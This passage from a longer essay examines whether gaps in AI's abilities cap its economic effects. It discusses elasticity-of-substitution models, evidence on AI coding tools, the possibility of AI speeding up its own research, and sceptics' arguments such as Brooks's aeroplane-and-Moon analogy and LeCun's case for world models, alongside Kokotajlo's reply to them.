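Y is total output, A is the output of the tasks AI can do, and L is the output of the tasks only people can do. The weight a sets how much AI's tasks count, and s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can replace the other. When A and L are both 1, Y is 1 for any s, and a is the share of total costs spent on AI's tasks.

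Suppose a is 0.9, L stays at 1, and the machines improve until A is 100. If s is 0.5, then r is −1, and output is 1/(0.9/100 + 0.1/1), or about 9.2. If s is 2, then r is 0.5, and output is (0.9·√100 + 0.1·√1)², or about 83. The machines have the same abilities and gaps in both cases, but output is about nine times higher in the second.

Further improvement hardly helps when s is 0.5. As A grows without limit, the term 0.9/A approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.1, which is 10. Output has a ceiling like this whenever s is below 1, but not when s is 1 or above.

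The ceiling of 10 holds only if the human tasks get no more labour than before. If people originally did all the work, spread evenly over the tasks, then nine-tenths of them now have nothing to do. If they could all move to the remaining tasks, L would rise from 1 to 10 and the ceiling from 10 to 100.

| Elasticity s | Output when A = 100 | Ceiling when A is unlimited | Ceiling if all released workers also move |
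|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 83 | none | none |

So AI could transform the economy even if sceptics are right that weak links cap its effect. An economy that reached a ceiling of 10 over thirty years would have grown by about 8% a year. But released workers can't all move to the remaining tasks, because some will lack the skills and some of those tasks may not need ten times as many people. The realistic ceiling lies somewhere in the wide range between the last two columns.

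The value of s matters at least as much. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) set it at 0.3 in their preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They rely mainly on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, which nearly always find values below 1. One survey of those studies supports an average of 0.3, and recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Firms in these studies could also change which tasks they gave to machines, which makes it easier to replace labour with capital. The figures should therefore, if anything, overstate how well one task replaces another.

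They also look at spending on computing. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily stand in for other inputs, businesses should be spending a growing share of their income on it. Instead, computing became so abundant and cheap that its share of income fell from about 4.3% in the dot-com boom to 3.0%.

The same thing happened to food and factory goods. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) connects this to Baumol's cost disease. Industries that improve quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of GDP, while those that improve slowly, perhaps including many services, take up more of it. Economic growth may therefore depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

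With s at 0.3, even extremely productive machines can have modest effects. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, and Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that unlimited productivity at everything software now does would raise GDP by less than 1%. They also consider AI that is infinitely productive at half of all paid labour, which stands in for every job someone could do remotely from a computer. That half accounts for a third of GDP, yet output would rise by only 18%. With s at 0.75, it would more than triple. Jones and Tonetti call these calculations warm-up exercises. They are questionable as forecasts because they hold everything else fixed, so the people who used to do half the economy's paid work don't take up any other.

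The argument also depends on what counts as a task. In the same paper, a task is something people have always had to do, such as tilling the soil, and inventors find new procedures for doing it. People first tilled by hand, then with an ox and plough, and then with a tractor guided by satellite navigation. The tractor's inability to use a hoe isn't a weak link, because the soil still gets tilled. Many items on sceptics' lists are procedures rather than tasks, as hunting was for Guzey's eagle. Jones and Tonetti's own candidates for work that people will keep for decades are more convincing than most. They include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom.

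Even if no machine can do X, customers may be able to do without the product that needs it. An earlier paper, *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, combines inputs that need one another with finished goods that easily replace one another. Renovating a house requires an electrician, but a buyer might instead choose a factory-built house wired by machines. In that case s is low between the inputs to each house but high between houses, and the economy can grow despite the weak link. The falling share of income paid to computers is some evidence that s is low across the whole economy, though it comes from a period when computers could do far less than they can now.

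### What happened to the extra code

Software development is a good place to look for weak links because each stage of the work leaves a record. A developer writes code and bundles related changes into a commit. A set of changes then goes to colleagues for review as a pull request, and someone later packages the project as a release with a version number. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through three generations of AI tools. The first generation suggested code as the developer typed, the second were agents that edited code alongside the developer, and the third were agents that worked alone until they had finished.

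The researchers paired each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. Comparing users with non-users would mislead, since keen developers may adopt new tools first and many apparent non-users have AI tools of their own. The researchers also ran the same comparison on coding tools that don't use AI, to check that the method didn't produce false gains. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations.

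| Stage of the work | Output after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between one stage's output and the human effort that goes into the next, which is even lower than the value Jones and Tonetti chose. In the two-group formula with s at 0.25, unlimited output from tasks that make up half the cost raises total output by at most 26% if nobody changes jobs.

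Some of the drop in the table comes from how output is measured rather than from a bottleneck. A machine can easily write ten lines where a person would write two, so lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. Releases are also a crude measure and can understate the work, because a small repair and a year's worth of new features each count as one. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly. Still, the fall from commits to releases is too large to dismiss, and human review is an obvious cause, because a person still has to check the pull requests that an agent can submit without help.

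The researchers then looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. New apps had become more common since mid-2025 in most of them, but people's total use of new apps in the three months after launch had not risen in any of them. A growing share of new apps found hardly any users. Either the additional apps are poor or people need time to discover them, and the data can't show which. Both explanations count against the expectation that more code would bring more benefit straight away. But if the limit is how many hours people spend on their phones, it has nothing to do with missing abilities, and a machine that matched people at everything would run into it too.

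The results also give the other side some support. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%, and all three generations of tools together raised them by 30%. The newer tools added to the gain partly because they do some of the work that follows writing the code, as well as the writing itself. A sceptic who took the 10% as AI's effect on shipped software would have been measuring only the tools available at the time.

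### Weak links outside the machine, and inside it

Review by colleagues is a weak link in how people use AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think there are many more weak links, and that they will keep AI's effects gradual. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their joint work, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the spread of those products. A language model is an invention, an AI code editor is a product, and people who use the editor to make simple apps for themselves are early adopters. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. Unreliable output, safety requirements, the habits of organisations and the law all slow progress from one stage to the next, and he expects the transformative effects to take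 decades.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor restate the thesis as a claim that a long causal chain connects what AI can do to its effects on society. They say that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves. If a laboratory's model got much better overnight, a hospital would still have the same rules and staff the next morning.

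This claim is only about speed, so someone could accept every stage of the chain and still expect AI to transform the whole economy eventually. The claim also applies less well to uses of AI that don't need outside approval. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model exists, without waiting for a hospital board or a regulator, and criminals don't wait for approval either. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the systems themselves. That is partly a recommendation, and people may not follow it if their competitors don't.

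Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks the main obstacle is the models' own limitations. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he rejects the idea that large companies have been slow to use language models because their managers are stodgy. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. These short, purely language-based tasks should be ideal for a language model, but he rated the models five out of ten.

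Patel found the models clever enough, but they did not keep improving. His human editors got better by noticing small things and learning what his audience liked. A model could pick up his preferences during a session, after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it lost them when the session ended. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one. No student would learn to play from the notes, however good they became.

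An inability to learn on the job is a stronger objection than an inability to do a particular task. If AI can't do one task out of ten, a firm can give that task to a person. But people become good at all ten by learning on the job, and nobody can do that learning for the machine. So Patel kept paying a human to rewrite his transcripts, even though a model could technically do the work. He guessed that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. The Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken, by contrast, had told him that even if progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years.

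*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* points out that AI companies were paying for special training to teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. If models will soon learn such things by themselves, the training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't imminent. This argument works against predictions of AGI, but less well against predictions of large economic effects, because special training might be expensive and still be worth buying. A company that has taught one model Excel can copy it, whereas each new employee has to learn from the beginning. *dwarkesh patel on continual learning*, a reply on LessWrong, reports from experience that once the technology is ready and the user has worked out how to make AI do something, the job is done. That is plausible for a task that is the same in every office, but it helps much less with the tastes of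 one boss, which was Patel's complaint.

Patel expects AI to have a large effect eventually. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does, and he expected abrupt change after that, because copies of a model could pool what they learned and one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. He thinks the lack of a single ability is holding back the value of all the others, which is why he is sceptical about the next few years but expects so much of the following decades.

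### If AI speeds up research first

Patel assumes that researchers will eventually supply the missing ability. The main reply to the weak-link argument is that AI could help them do it. A machine with large gaps might still be good at the things research needs. If it speeds up science, especially AI research, the gaps may not last long.

The simple formula leaves out this possibility. It assumes people use up each task's output in the same period, so automating a small industry can have only a small effect. But people can apply a research result to many other tasks for years. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and colleagues had already allowed for this. In Aghion and colleagues' model, bottlenecks may hold growth back, but growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

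The word "fully" matters because research has weak links of its own. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The formula can show how much such weak links limit the speedup. If AI does 90% of a laboratory's work a hundred times faster than before, and s is 0.5, research goes 9.2 times as fast even with the weak link, and the laboratory does ten years' work in about thirteen months. But if half the cost of the research lies in experiments that nobody can speed up, research can go at most twice as fast. Much of the disagreement about automated AI research is over how much of it is thinking rather than waiting for computers to finish a run.

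Faster research also has to make up for ideas getting harder to find. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the percentage growth of ideas is proportional to R/Q³, where R is research effort and Q is the stock of ideas. When Q doubles, research effort has to be eight times as large to keep ideas growing at the same rate. The feedback from AI to AI research sustains itself only if each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to produce the next improvement at least as quickly. Otherwise, progress speeds up for a while and then slows. The exponent comes from a calibration for the whole economy, but ideas about AI might be easier or harder to find than ideas in general.

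In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson modelled the period in which AI still has gaps but already speeds up its own development. The period begins when AI can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and ends when it can readily do 100%. Davidson measures the distance between these two points in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. As AI takes over more of the research on chips and algorithms, it covers the remaining distance faster, and his median estimate for the whole period was about three years. But the distance is an input to the model. Someone who believes that the last few abilities are far harder than the rest would choose a larger number, and someone who thinks they need an entirely different kind of system would say that no amount of effective compute is enough.

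Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the 26% figure deserves some caution, though the increase is hard to doubt. The figure also doesn't measure how much Claude sped up research. If the 26% is a share of costs and Claude did that work infinitely fast, then with s at 0.5 the company would get 35% more research, or 83% more if the researchers this freed could all move to the remaining work. Also in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining.

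People who rely on the research reply therefore have to assume that AI research has no large weak link of its own, or that AI will remove it early. They also have to assume that the abilities AI gains first will help it gain the ones it lacks. Progress in mathematics and programming might produce a machine that learns on the job, but it is less clear that it would produce one that can calm a frightened patient.

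Besides assuming that s is below 1, sceptics have to assume that the human tasks make up a large enough share of costs, or are hard enough for released workers to move into, to keep the ceiling low. They also have to assume that X stays missing for as long as the forecast runs. Two simulations in Jones and Tonetti's paper set s at 0.3 but produce very different results, because machines improve and take over more tasks at different speeds. When machines improve as they have across American private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. When machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

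Jones and Tonetti ran their slower simulation twice, once with 3% of tasks that machines could never do and once with every task eventually automated. The two paths were indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Growth in that economy is slow because many tasks have not been automated yet. The few tasks that machines will never do start to matter only when almost everything else is automated.

Their measurements are weaker than their theory. To estimate the share of tasks machines had taken over, they asked ChatGPT, which put it at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They call this measurement "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, but that minimum drops to 0.1 if automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported.

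Their model also assumes that research is made from the same mix of goods as everything else, so AI can't automate research sooner than the rest of the economy. That assumption may be right, but it rules out from the start the reply that AI could automate research first. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to economists' belief that weak links are serious constraints. One critic, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), finds much of what Jones says sensible but still expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

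The weak-link argument is about benefits, but Jones points out that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link can do great damage. A hospital needs its power, records, drugs and staff all at once, so AI has to help with all of them to make the hospital much better, while an attacker has to disable only one. Jones's example is a system far better than people at writing software, which someone could use to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. The system could be used this way even if it lacked nearly everything else on the sceptics' lists.

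## The case that present methods will not reach human-level ability

Some of the best-known sceptics about AI agree that a machine with large gaps in its abilities could have very large effects, but they doubt that engineers can close those gaps by improving present methods. Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, holds both views and uses flight to explain how they are compatible.

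### Aeroplanes, rockets and the Moon

Brooks (2020) wrote in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* that in surveys of experts on how long human-level AI will take, his estimate is usually ten or twenty times longer than the second most pessimistic one.

In Brooks's analogy, deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, did for AI what the engine did for flying machines. Aircraft went on to transform war, trade and travel, and he expects AI to have enormous effects too. But no aeroplane engine today works like those of 1903 or even 1920, and he thinks deep learning will likewise one day look quaint, barely viable and "woefully energy inefficient".

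Brooks compares current AI to an aeroplane and human-level intelligence to the Moon. He says that another hundred years of improvements to the basic architecture of current AI will not get there, because the trip takes a rocket, which is not just an overdeveloped aeroplane. The two share some technology, but a rocket depends on different principles and equations. Wings and propellers work by pushing on air, which runs out on the way to the Moon. A rocket needs no air, because it carries everything it burns and gets its thrust by throwing the exhaust out behind it.

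Brooks adds that nobody yet knows how deep the gravity well is. A gravity well is a picture of a planet's pull as a hole that a spacecraft has to climb out of, and a deeper hole takes more speed to escape. The depth matters a great deal because of the rocket equation:

mass at launch / mass at the end = e^(v/u)

Here v is the total change of speed the journey needs and u is the speed of the exhaust. If u is 3 km per second, a rocket must start with about 20 times its final mass for a journey that needs 9 km per second, and about 150 times for one that needs 15. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published this equation in 1903, the year the Wright brothers first flew, so engineers could work out how hard it would be to reach the Moon decades before they had a rocket that could get there. AI researchers have no such equation, and they don't know the equivalent of v.

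This makes every forecast less certain, including Brooks's own, since the well might be shallow. His claim that aeroplanes can't reach the Moon doesn't depend on the well's depth, because aeroplanes need air and we can measure where it gets too thin. For the same claim to hold for AI, present methods must also need something that runs out before they reach human-level ability. The analogy can't show that such a thing exists, so the case has to rest on facts about AI.

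The history of flight also suggests that if AI needs a new method, as travel to the Moon needed rockets, the wait need not be long. Astronauts walked on the Moon less than 66 years after the Wrights' first flight, and aircraft companies made much of their equipment. Boeing built the first stage of the rocket, and Grumman, which made fighters for the American navy, built the lander. Today's AI might similarly help people invent its replacement, even if it could never reach human level itself.

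Brooks accepts the first two premises of the argument from missing abilities, since he thinks AI lacks some abilities people have and expects it to lack them for a very long time. But he rejects the generality premise, because he thinks AI will have enormous effects without a person's general competence. Someone who cites his forecast as a reason to expect little from AI is therefore drawing a conclusion he rejects.

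Brooks (2021) also wrote, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, that nearly every successful deployment of AI either has a person somewhere in the loop or is in a setting where mistakes do little harm. A machine with missing abilities can still have a large effect under either condition. Airliners still have pilots, and a bad result from a search engine wastes only a few seconds. But the need for a person limits how much labour a machine can save, so Brooks's account fits a sector-level transformation more easily than an economy-wide one.

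A reader who replied to Brooks's post objected that there are useful intermediate steps between aeroplanes and the Moon. Satellites are one example. The first went up in 1957, twelve years before anyone walked on the Moon, and satellites for weather, communication and navigation have since affected daily life far more than the landings did. AI well short of human level might also be worth a great deal, and the money it earned could pay for the next step. But even the lowest satellite needs a rocket. If the intermediate AI systems also depend on a principle nobody has found, improving present methods won't produce them either.

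### The man in the tree

Hubert Dreyfus used an earlier version of Brooks's Moon comparison in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper he wrote for the RAND Corporation, where Armer worked. He was attacking the editors of the anthology that included Armer's chapter, who had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus said that by that definition the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress toward a flight to the Moon.

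Dreyfus wanted to know which of two situations AI was in. Progress might be like approaching the speed of light, where each gain takes more effort than the last but the path is continuous. Or researchers might be like a man trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree, who makes progress until he gets to the top. Armer had allowed that machines might have some upper limit, but he saw no evidence that the machines of his day were close to it. Dreyfus thought they were very close, citing the field's record of quick early success followed by a stall.

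Translation was his clearest example. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, but over the next ten years five government agencies spent about $16 million without getting a program that translated well. Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960, the chess program he had written with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

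Dreyfus blamed these failures on the lack of three human abilities that he thought no digital computer could have: using information at the edge of attention, telling the essential from the incidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He concluded that translating ordinary language or recognising varied and distorted patterns would require computers "of an entirely different sort".

His predictions show that a critic can be right that a method has limits and still be wrong about which goals lie beyond them. He was right that the methods of 1965 would not reach human-level ability. Programs made of hand-written rules never translated languages well, and neural networks that learn from examples have since taken over the job. He had looked for the new principle in the hardware, but it was in the software, since those networks run on digital computers. He was also wrong to think that chess programs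 could make only limited progress by counting out possible moves. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion largely by searching enormous numbers of moves very fast.

Dreyfus, like Brooks, still saw uses for computers. He suggested that a chess player who could hand the counting to a machine would be "a formidable opponent", and he recommended the same partnership for translation and problem-solving.

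The mistake Dreyfus had in mind is called the "first-step fallacy", a name that Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) traces to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is the assumption that any improvement in a program is a step along a single path to general intelligence. Mitchell's examples include Deep Blue and GPT-3, which people hailed as such steps. She also quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, whose version of the image has a monkey as the climber.

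A LessWrong post, *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, mocks the idea that climbing Everest is a good start on a trip to the Moon. Measured by distance, the climber has made progress, covering nearly 9 of the 384,000 kilometres, but the climb does nothing to help them reach the Moon. The same page also describes the opposite error of working directly on a problem and getting nowhere, when work on related problems would have revealed the solution.

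All of these images conveniently use a tree or a mountain, whose top everyone can see, so the climber looks foolish from the start. Nobody knows where the present methods of AI stop, and rising test scores don't show whether that limit is near or far.

### What large language models lack, according to LeCun

Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, says he knows what present methods are missing. His criticism is narrower than Brooks's and concerns large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text. He thinks LLMs will never reach human level because text contains too little of what people know about the world.

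Yann LeCun called the expectation of human-level LLMs "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said the models are helpless in the physical world because they can't predict what their actions will do. He wants to replace them with systems that have a world model, which predicts the state that would follow if the system took a given action in the current state. The system can then compare several actions before it acts and choose the best.

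In October 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), Yann LeCun told an audience in Seoul that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He took this as evidence of a huge gap between understanding language and understanding the real world.

LeCun supports the claim with a calculation he gave in an interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*. (Her firm is an investor in AMI Labs, which LeCun founded to build world models and which has raised over $1 billion.) A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends the brain data along roughly a million nerve fibres, at about one byte per second per fibre. The total for two eyes is about 10^14 bytes, roughly the size of all the text used to train a modern LLM, which would take a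 person something like 400,000 years to read. So a small child has already taken in as much raw data as the largest models, and nearly all of the child's data is about the physical world.

The calculation shows that a lot of data exists outside text, but not that a machine needs it. Much of what reaches the eye is repetition, since one moment looks almost exactly like the next. Children born blind still learn to talk and reason, so those 10^14 bytes can't be essential to human intelligence. The calculation also weakens the example of the teenager, who has watched objects move for sixteen years before the first driving lesson.

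LeCun explains more persuasively why learning from video is hard. If someone balances a pen on a hand and lets go, anyone can predict that it will fall, but not in which direction, let alone the exact image a camera would record. He says he failed for about ten years because his systems tried to predict every pixel. His current design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, reduces the scene to an abstract summary and then predicts only the summary, leaving out details that nobody could foresee.

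It is unclear whether LeCun's design would count as a rocket in Brooks's analogy. Like current systems, it is a neural network that learns from data, so Brooks might regard it as a better aeroplane engine. People who say that present methods won't reach human level can mean digital computers, as Dreyfus did, or the whole architecture of current AI, as Brooks does, or only LLMs. A narrower claim is easier to defend but implies less about when human-level AI will arrive. LeCun said at Brown that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced they were on a good path to human-level AI. He added that it would probably be much harder than people think, but his forecast is far more optimistic than Brooks's.

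LeCun also distinguishes usefulness from human-level ability. He told Gamble that today's models are useful and have a market, and that they work well in programming and mathematics because reasoning there is largely symbol manipulation. These two exceptions matter more than he suggests, because AI research is largely programming and mathematics.

In Paris in September 2026, LeCun responded to a call from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for the industry to slow down. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports that he questioned whether LLMs could endanger humanity at all, arguing that their abilities are very limited and that they aren't a viable path to humanlike intelligence. He keeps these two claims apart elsewhere. Like Richard Scherl's remark about the gap between machines and people, his argument is reassuring only if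 the harm depends on humanlike intelligence.

### Longs and Shorty

Brooks, Dreyfus and LeCun each point to something that people have and machines lack, and infer that human-level AI is far away or needs a new approach. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, gave a careful reply to this kind of inference in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), which also uses birds and aeroplanes. He argued that the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency are almost no evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build. His subject was when transformative AI would arrive, and like Karnofsky, he thought such a system could be worse than people at some things.

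He presents the dispute as two matching conversations, one about AI today and the other about flying machines in the late 1800s. In both, Shorty expects a breakthrough soon and Longs doesn't. Shorty says that brains are giant neural networks, so people can probably build intelligent machines by building giant neural networks. Shorty thinks size and training time are the key factors. Once computers can train a network as big as a brain for as long as a human lifetime, people should need only a few years to work out the remaining details. In the conversation about flight, Shorty's key factor is how much power an engine gives for its weight. Once engines match a bird's muscles on that measure, people should need only a few years to work out the details of a flying machine.

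Longs replies that artificial networks learn differently from brains, leave out most of the chemistry in a nerve cell and can't repurpose themselves after damage. He adds that brains learn from much less data and nobody knows why. His Victorian counterpart says that flying machines don't flap, leave out the tiny eddies between feathers and can't grow new feathers, and that nobody knows how birds soar for long distances without flapping. Both think it presumptuous to expect engineers to do in a few years what took evolution billions of generations.

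The Victorian Longs sounds as reasonable as the modern one, but he was wrong. Kokotajlo supports this with a graph of the power-to-weight ratio of engines over time. The ratio rises through the nineteenth century, and powered flight arrives at about the time engines match bird muscle. Kokotajlo had guessed this before he saw any data. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the engine of the Wrights' aeroplane, found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle, and hired a research assistant to collect the rest of the data.

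Kokotajlo lists some gaps in the data. His assistant couldn't find figures for many early engines, most of the steam figures use the weight of the whole locomotive, and the value for birds comes from a single species. None of this would move the crossing point by much. A more serious limitation is that flight was invented only once, so the graph shows only one crossing.

There is also a physical reason to expect something like what the graph shows. In level flight, ignoring losses in the propeller,

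power needed = weight × speed / lift-to-drag ratio

An aircraft's lift-to-drag ratio measures how good its shape is. At 15 metres per second, an aircraft with a ratio of 10 needs about 15 watts for each kilogram it weighs, and one with a ratio of 5 needs about 30. An engine twice as powerful for the same weight therefore lets a designer use a shape half as good. Kokotajlo's main point about brute force is that better engines make it easier to find a design that works, though he doesn't claim that a bigger engine would have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine work. He thinks larger networks and longer training likewise make it easier to find AI designs that work.

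He infers that insight and experiment determined who invented the airplane, but not the decade in which it was invented. The failure of Samuel Langley, the Wrights' main American rival, fits both parts of this claim. Langley's engine produced over four times the power of theirs for not much more weight, but his aircraft still fell into the Potomac River on 8 December 1903, so power alone was clearly not enough. The Wrights flew nine days later, so Langley's mistakes did not delay the invention.

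To show how simple a flying machine could be with engines a hundred times better, Kokotajlo imagined a U-shaped craft with a rotor at each tip, and wrongly assumed that a low centre of gravity would keep it upright. A pendulum swings back because its pivot stays fixed, but when this craft tips over, its rotors tip with it and push it sideways, and nothing turns it back. He later called the error embarrassing but still stands by the essay. The error shows a limit of the argument from brute force, because more power can make up for a poor shape but can't make an unstable craft stable. Modern drones are also unstable, and they stay upright because sensors and computers correct the rotors many times a second.

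It may soon be easier to judge whether Shorty is right about AI. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in thirty years, and the largest training runs had passed that number by 2023. By that measure, the few years Shorty allowed for working out the details are nearly over. But if size means the number of connections, even the largest networks are probably smaller than a brain, which has 100 trillion or more. Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" vague, so he doesn't specify which measure to use.

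### Why evolution makes things complicated

Kokotajlo argues that the human brain would look just as it does now even if transformative AI were easy, meaning that a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough. Evolution could not have used the simple design, because a brain ten times bigger would need ten times the energy, slow its owner down and make birth even more dangerous. It could not have used ten times the training either, because an animal with a childhood that long would probably die before it finished. Finding clever shortcuts added almost no burden, because evolution was already testing millions of individuals over millions of generations.

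He also suggests that much of the brain's complexity may have little to do with ability. A blank brain that could learn anything might learn to want anything, but evolution favours animals that want to survive and reproduce, so many of our instincts may exist to keep us wanting those things.

Suppose someone thinks transformative AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If a complicated brain is certain to evolve in the hard case and 95% likely to evolve in the easy one, then learning that brains are complicated should raise their probability that AI is hard only from 50% to about 51%. Further examples of complexity add little if evolution would have produced those in either case too.

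The argument removes a reason to think that AI is hard without showing that it is easy. It also doesn't apply to evidence from machines themselves. Dreyfus's account of ten years of failed translation programs describes what happened when people tried to build them, and doesn't depend on how complicated the brain is.

### Which missing properties count

From this Kokotajlo derives a test for any property X that brains have and AI lacks. To count as a reason to think transformative AI is far off, X has to pass both parts:

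- Transformative AI probably requires X.
- Researchers won't work out how to give AI X fairly soon after they have enough size and training time.

Aeroplanes fly without flapping, so flapping fails the first part. They do need control in the air, so control passes the first part, but it fails the second because the Wrights worked it out within a few years. Kokotajlo gives three reasons why a missing property may not stay missing for long. Engineers can search through designs more efficiently than evolution does, make the search easier by adding size and training, and borrow ideas from nature. Brooks agrees that engineers can borrow from nature. *Rodney Brooks on compromising about human-level AI* (2022) quotes him as saying that birds influenced the Wrights in several ways and that studying flying animals still informs aircraft design, as with the upturned winglets at the tips of modern jet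 wings.

Kokotajlo chose data efficiency as his example because he thought it had a better chance than most of passing. The weak form of the argument is that people learn from far less data than AI does, and that a person who learned as inefficiently as AI would be severely disabled. He answers that a bird that used energy as wastefully as an aeroplane would soon die, yet aeroplanes work fine.

He then builds a stronger version, drawing on the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Some jobs, such as answering calls or driving lorries, produce plenty of data, but automating them would not transform the world. The transformative jobs are more like running a company, leading an army or designing new chips. An AI that learned these slowly would make many damaging mistakes, and by the time it had enough experience, the world might have changed. On the second part of the test, researchers have tried for decades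 to make machines learn from less data. Larger networks need less, but if the trend continues, even networks many times larger would still need more than people do.

Kokotajlo called this a good argument but didn't accept it. He had made up its factual claims because they would persuade him if true, and some seemed false to him. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines needed a bird's energy efficiency or its control in the air. Planes turned out not to need to match birds' energy efficiency, and control wasn't difficult enough to stop people from building them.

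The shortage of data has become more pressing. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power that companies use for training grows fourfold each year. Five years at those rates would bring 16% more text and about a thousand times more computing power. If present methods depend on something that could run out, as a plane depends on air that runs out on the way to the Moon, new human writing is the most obvious candidate.

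Researchers have therefore started to ask how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text when computing is unlimited. *Pre-training under infinite compute* limited its models to 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and found several ways to get more out of that text. One was to train a model and then use it to teach a second model of the same design and size. The second model predicted text better than the first.

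*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reviews similar work. A model can read the same text up to four times and learn almost as much as it would from new text, but further passes quickly become less useful. Two techniques still help well beyond the point where a model trained in the ordinary way starts to memorise its examples: heavy regularisation, which penalises a model for fitting its data too closely, and combining the predictions of several models. A benchmark called slowrun fixes the training text at 100 million tokens, which is close to the number of words a child might hear by early adolescence.

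These results count against one of the stronger argument's premises, that more computing will do little for data efficiency. Developers can use spare computing to make up for missing text, as Kokotajlo expected. But Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory that raised $180 million to work on this problem, estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. By that estimate, a method that cut the need for text tenfold would still leave people at least 10,000 times more data-efficient.

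That estimate depends on what counts as data. If an adult has heard and read 100 million words, and a model trains on 20 trillion, the ratio is 200,000, which is within the company's range. LeCun counts bytes instead, and estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as many as the model, which leaves hardly any gap. Both counts can be right. People need far fewer words than an LLM does, perhaps partly because they have so much other experience to attach the words to. If so, training on video might close some of the gap without a new principle of learning.

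The founders of Flapping Airplanes think new principles are necessary. In *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M to rethink how AI models learn*, they told The Mainstream that they want to try radically different things, and that the brain proves other learning methods exist. The company's name is a joke about their aim, which is to build an aeroplane that borrows some useful ideas from birds rather than to build a bird. Like Brooks, they doubt present methods will be enough, but since they started a company, they presumably don't expect to wait a century for an alternative.

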